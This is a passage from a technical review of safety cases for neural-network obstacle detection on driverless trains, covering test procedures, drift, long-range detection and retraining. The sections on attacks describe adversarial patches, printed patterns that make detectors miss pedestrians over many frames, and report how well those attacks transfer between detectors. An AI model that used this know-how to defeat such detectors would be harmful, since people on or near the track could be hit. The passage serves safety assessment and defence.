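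Missing test data delayed the project, according to Röhrig (2025) in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the report for TÜV Rheinland. The partners extended the work by three months, to March 2025, but the final safety case was still ready only near the end. Röhrig adds that each developer must prove that its own measures are effective enough for the required SIL.

TÜV NORD expects assessors of such systems to spend less time checking conformity with rules and more time making individual expert judgements. Two competent assessors could then reach different verdicts on the same detector, so it becomes more important to record the reasons for each threshold. Both companies criticise frankly, but they were partners in the project, so their reviews are not independent approvals.

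### KI-LOK's procedure and the question of completeness

KI-LOK's procedure starts with the railway line. Leuschel and colleagues summarise it in five steps:

1. Describe the operational design domain as an ontology with probabilities.
2. Generate varied test scenes in a 3D simulation.
3. Evaluate the network alone and as part of the train, including adversarial attacks, a search for weak spots and a formal model of the whole system.
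4. Monitor safety properties while the train is running.
5. If the result is not safe enough, change the domain or improve the network with more data.

The procedure estimates how often the network will make errors in service, and engineers can use this rate elsewhere in the safety case. The estimate is valid only if the test data are representative of the railway line.

| | safe.trAIn | KI-LOK |
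|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Known weaknesses of machine learning | The line and its conditions |
| Adversarial attacks | Left out, with a written argument | Part of the evaluation |
| Result | A requirement met for each concern | An expected error rate |
| Main assumption | The list includes every important concern | The test data represent the line |

Zeller and Schnitzer object that it is unclear whether a safety case built with KI-LOK's procedure is complete. The objection is reasonable. For example, the five steps do not mention wrong labels, so a developer who followed them could overlook a systematic labelling error that affects both training and test images. A list of concerns that included labelling errors would at least prompt developers to check for them.

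But the objection applies to safe.trAIn as well. Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim that lists such as theirs are complete, and they recommend adding concerns that come up in a particular project. Schnitzer and colleagues also concede that addressing every concern on a list does not provide an estimate of the probability of harm. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since an assessor could use KI-LOK's tests to estimate the failure rate and safe.trAIn's list to look for gaps in the evidence behind that estimate.

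### Tracing behaviour back to requirements

Thomas and Conrad consider why the usual argument for safety software fails for neural networks. An assessor of ordinary software can trace a requirement, such as braking for an obstacle within 500 metres, to the lines of code that carry it out, but no particular weight in a neural network corresponds to detecting a person in the rain. Reviewers also cannot check the weights by reading them, although tests can replace part of that review.

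One proposal is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into many small pieces, called micro-ODDs. One might be "a person on straight single track, 200 to 300 metres away, at dusk in light rain". The developer confirms that the training data include this situation and tests the network on it separately. Explanation methods might then identify the parts of the network that respond to it, which would partly restore the missing link between requirement and program.

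Dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into micro-ODDs makes a failed test much easier to interpret, but their number grows quickly with each added attribute. Ten attributes with four values each give 1,048,576 micro-ODDs. Supporting a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 successful tests in each micro-ODD, or about 315 million in total. Developers will have to merge most of the micro-ODDs, and each merger can hide a situation in which the network fails.

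Thomas and Conrad expect that a single network developed with such care might reach basic integrity, the level below SIL 1, or perhaps SIL 1 itself. Any higher integrity has to come from the design of the whole system, for example from different detectors working in parallel, a conventional checker, or a comparison with a map. The Bremen calculation showed how much the benefit of using parallel detectors depends on their failing independently.

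They also want engineers to record how sure they are of each part of the argument, and to build the safety case alongside the train so that weak parts can influence the design. Recording confidence matters because a long list of fairly convincing arguments can still make a weak case. If a safety case depends on 17 independent claims and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 42%. At 99% each, it is 84%. Real claims are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

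### Four concerns that safe.trAIn could not close

Zeller and Schnitzer name four concerns that the project could not show to be under control.

**Synthetic data.** The method requires both the network's scores and its internal activity patterns to be similar for real and synthetic images. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that demonstrates this well enough, and the project did not manage it either.

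Developers need a way to find corner cases, the rare situations within the operational design domain (ODD), and the train must reliably recognise situations that were absent from the training data. The project's monitor, PROWL, correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box as unfamiliar, but these examples don't establish a detection rate.

*RailVQA* (2026) shows that detectors still miss obstacles. In one test, an object detector reported nothing in 20 successive frames while a bicycle lay across the rails. The software then instructed a second model, which can interpret images and text, to ignore the detector and examine the frames itself, and this model found the bicycle. However, its instructions had named bicycles as something detectors often miss, and the question implied that something was happening on the track. Because of these hints, the test is better evidence that the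 detector can fail than that a second model can make up for it.

A detector should indicate when its answer is unreliable, whether because the image is too dark, the conditions are outside its domain or it has learned too little about the object. Zeller and Schnitzer say that the project did not address this, but in a presentation from the same year, Zeller describes the uncertainty calculation as partly implemented. Most likely, the team built some of the functions but produced no evidence that they were good enough.

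Data drift is a change over time in the images a train's cameras record, for instance because a railway installs new lighting or a camera ages. Methods for detecting drift exist, but the project had not applied them to its train. A fall in recall is especially hard to notice because nobody labels the images from a train in service, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as lower confidence scores or disagreement with lidar.

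### New kinds of obstacle

The remaining concern is concept drift, which strictly means that the correct answer for the same input changes. Zeller and Schnitzer consider it irrelevant because they assume that obstacles will not change much during a train's life (humans, for example, will not evolve in that time).

This is true of humans but not of everything else on the track. On 15 January 2026, a Brightline passenger train in Miami hit a delivery robot stuck on the rails, but no injuries were reported. Patronis (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the national accident investigators that the expected growth in autonomous vehicles could increase the risk at level crossings. Lassen (2026), in *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident*, reported that most people had treated the video of the collision as a joke. The event is a useful test case for a detector trained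 before such robots were common.

Under the strict definition, the robot is an example of data drift, because it is a new kind of object whose correct label is still "obstacle". That does not help the argument much, since data drift is one of the four concerns the project left open. Strict concept drift could also occur. For example, a railway might decide that trains should no longer brake for small robots, or should start braking for an animal they used to ignore. The same image would then require a different response.

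In their 2023 account of the project's process, Zeller and colleagues listed changes in the operating environment and in legislation as reasons for retraining, and wanted the train to monitor for both kinds of drift in service. Concept drift therefore belongs in the safety case. Practical evidence could include a yearly review of incident reports for new kinds of object, followed by tests of the detector on each.

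### Attacks on the scene

Published railway methods do not adequately cover four hazards: deliberate attacks on the scene, failures that persist across frames and sensors, small objects at long range, and the loss of evidence after retraining.

Attacks remain an open hazard mainly because safe.trAIn excluded them. In its risk analysis, the project rated the likelihood that someone would create adversarial examples to control the train's behaviour as negligible. Schnitzer and colleagues add that even researchers doubt the benefit of testing and strengthening networks against attacks. For this they cite a paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which is an odd choice because the pair developed stronger attacks so that designers could measure robustness properly. The project had also instructed developers, in its 2023 process, to collect adversarial examples when preparing their data.

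Recent experiments make such attacks look easier. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a pattern printed on a sheet of A4 paper, and the researchers filmed the scene with a phone inside a vehicle. The detector missed the pedestrian, although it had detected the same person wearing a blank sheet with a confidence above 0.9. Zhu and colleagues made patches that transfer between networks, which suggests that an attacker may not need the train's own network.

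Neither experiment involved a train. In the usual example, an A4 sheet at 300 m covers about 1.4 × 2 pixels, so an A4-sized pattern threatens trams and slow trains more than fast trains.

Defences are still not specific to trains. The KTH Railway Group in Sweden helped to fund *SpaNN* (2025), a method for finding several adversarial patches in one image. KI-LOK includes attacks in its evaluation, but Leuschel and colleagues report no trial with a printed pattern beside a track. A project that still wants to exclude attacks should at least state what would make it reconsider, such as a published attack that works at its train's stopping distance.

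### Failures that last across frames and sensors

The track-detector requirement averages scores over images, so scattered errors and a long run of them can produce the same average. Suppose a test contains 200 approaches to a person, with 100 frames each, and the detector misses the person in 5% of the frames. It might miss five frames in every approach, and the train may still brake in time every time, or it might miss every frame in ten approaches, and the train hits ten people.

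Some attacks are now designed to make a detector miss an object in many consecutive frames. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes a printed pattern, optimised to do this, for hiding pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a road. In physical tests, the pattern reduced a detector's average confidence from 84% to 39%. It also remained effective against a system that combines information over time and a defence designed to find patches. The view from a train is lower and changes faster, so these figures may not apply to rail. But the result weakens the assumption that later frames will correct an early miss.

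Combining different sensors, as safe.trAIn's design does, should help. But no published railway test applies the same lasting disturbance to all the sensors and counts how often the whole system fails to brake. Without such a test, the safety case has to assume that the sensors fail independently, which is doubtful because fog can impair several of them at once.

### Small objects at long range

safe.trAIn set a detection range of 600 m, enough for a train braking at 1 m/s² to stop from about 125 km/h. According to TÜV NORD, the system did not achieve this range. A person that far away is only about 1.3 pixels wide in the usual example. If someone labelling the image draws the box one pixel too wide, its area grows by three quarters, so even the correct answers become unreliable.

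More recent projects have mostly avoided the problem by limiting speed. In the German project AutomatedTrain, Digitale Schiene Deutschland and its partners automate trips to and from sidings, without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h. A train braking at 1 m/s² can stop from that speed in 62 m. The signalling system also keeps other trains away, so obstacle detection does not have to cover them. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes a successful demonstration on an open network.

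This is a sensible way to start, and it provides real experience of driverless running, but not evidence for a regional train at 120 km/h. No published railway study appears to measure how much recall a detector loses to rain, blur or attack when a person is several hundred metres away. Such a study would need many recordings of people at known distances, taken in the same places with and without the disturbance.

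### Retraining and the loss of earlier evidence

Retraining a network can change any of its weights, and so its response to any image. A robustness proof for the old network therefore doesn't apply to the retrained one, and the old test scores are only a guide to how the retrained network will score. In ordinary software, by contrast, a developer who changes one function can often show that the rest still works as before.

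Zeller and colleagues expect frequent model updates, because no training set can include every situation. They leave open how an assessor could reuse earlier results after a change. Their project partly automated the repetition of tests, and bridgefield's *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* covers a partner's work on evaluating models in a standard way. Automation makes retesting less work, but it does not show which earlier results are still valid.

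Repeated testing can also let an inadequate detector pass by chance. Suppose a detector must complete 300 approaches without a miss to support a claim that its miss rate is below 1%. A detector that really misses 1.5% has about a 1% chance of passing. If the developers try 50 versions of that quality, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 42%. Reusing the same 300 approaches increases the risk further, because the developers gradually learn what the test contains. The assessor therefore needs a set of approaches that the developers have never seen, and a record of every failed attempt.

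A better average can also hide new failures. If the old version missed 20 of 1,000 people and the new one misses ten, eight of those ten may still be people the old version found. If all eight were sitting on the track, the update has introduced a new hazard, which the assessor will see only by comparing the two versions case by case.

Carmakers face the same problem with software updates. According to SafeTRANS's *Schlussbericht* on the German automotive project ADSO, new methods that make the effects of safety-critical changes easier to trace reduced the effort and cost of safety evidence in four industrial trials. Such tracing works best when engineers know which part of the program they have changed, but retraining doesn't confine changes to a known part of a network. Until there is another way to trace those changes, the cautious course is to treat each retrained network as a new component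 and repeat the full set of tests, including the searches for weather and pixel changes that make it fail.
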